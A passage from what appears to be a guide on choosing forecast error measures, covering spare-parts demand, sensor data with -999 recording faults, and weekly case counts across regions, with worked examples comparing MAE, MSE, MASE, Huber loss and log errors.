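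MAE and MASE are poor choices for both tasks. An easy way to check a measure is to include a forecast of zero among the methods being compared. If the zero forecast scores best, the measure is unlikely to help choose between real methods.

The M5 competition's dollar weights suit a retailer more than a maintenance department, since running out of a cheap seal can ground an aircraft. Weights based on the cost of running out of each part would be better. Scaled errors are undefined for parts that had no sales in the training data, so the evaluator also needs a rule for those parts. One option is to divide their errors by a typical denominator for similar parts.

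### Sensor data with recording faults

If a temperature sensor sometimes records −999 when its connection fails, the evaluator should first remove these impossible values and check suspicious ones against a neighboring sensor. Removing readings just because they are far from the forecast would hide large forecast errors.

If faulty records remain in the data, MAE is a sensible main measure as long as the ordinary errors are roughly symmetric. Suppose the true temperature is 20°C, but it is wrongly recorded as −999. One forecaster predicts 21°C and another predicts 15°C. Under squared error, the faulty record gives the worse forecaster an advantage of 12,204, and the better one needs 509 correctly recorded hours with the same temperature and forecasts to overcome it. Under absolute error, two such hours are enough.

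Huber loss is a reasonable alternative, with δ set from the sensor's normal errors on earlier data. But it did slightly worse than absolute error on the faulty records in the simulation by Taggart and colleagues, and MAE has no threshold to choose. MSLE can't handle ordinary winter temperatures or values of −999.

Scaled errors such as MASE need care if a sensor can get stuck. MASE divides the forecast's mean absolute error by the mean absolute change between consecutive training readings. If a sensor repeats one value for half the training period, that mean change roughly halves and the sensor's MASE roughly doubles. If the purpose is to warn of overheating, the evaluator should also check the real high readings with a measure that doesn't give them less weight.

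### Weekly case counts across regions of very different size

If a health agency wants to know which model best tracks the spread of a disease everywhere, including small regions, relative errors matter more than errors in raw case counts. The mean absolute error of ln(1 + cases) is then a good main measure. Forecasting the median minimizes its expected value, whereas the forecast that minimizes expected MSLE depends on the added 1.

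Hewamalage and colleagues rate the scaled errors MASE and RMSSE as unsuitable for series that change level suddenly, as epidemics do. If a region's weekly count changed by 10 on average during a quiet training period, an error of 500 in the next wave scores 50. The same error scores 1 in a region of the same size whose training data include a wave and have an average weekly change of 500.

The agency should check how much weight the chosen constant gives the smallest regions, and decide in advance what to do when a correction makes a weekly count negative. A hospital planner who needs the total number of cases should instead use squared error on the original counts, because the regional means add up to the mean of the total, and a large region's errors affect more beds.
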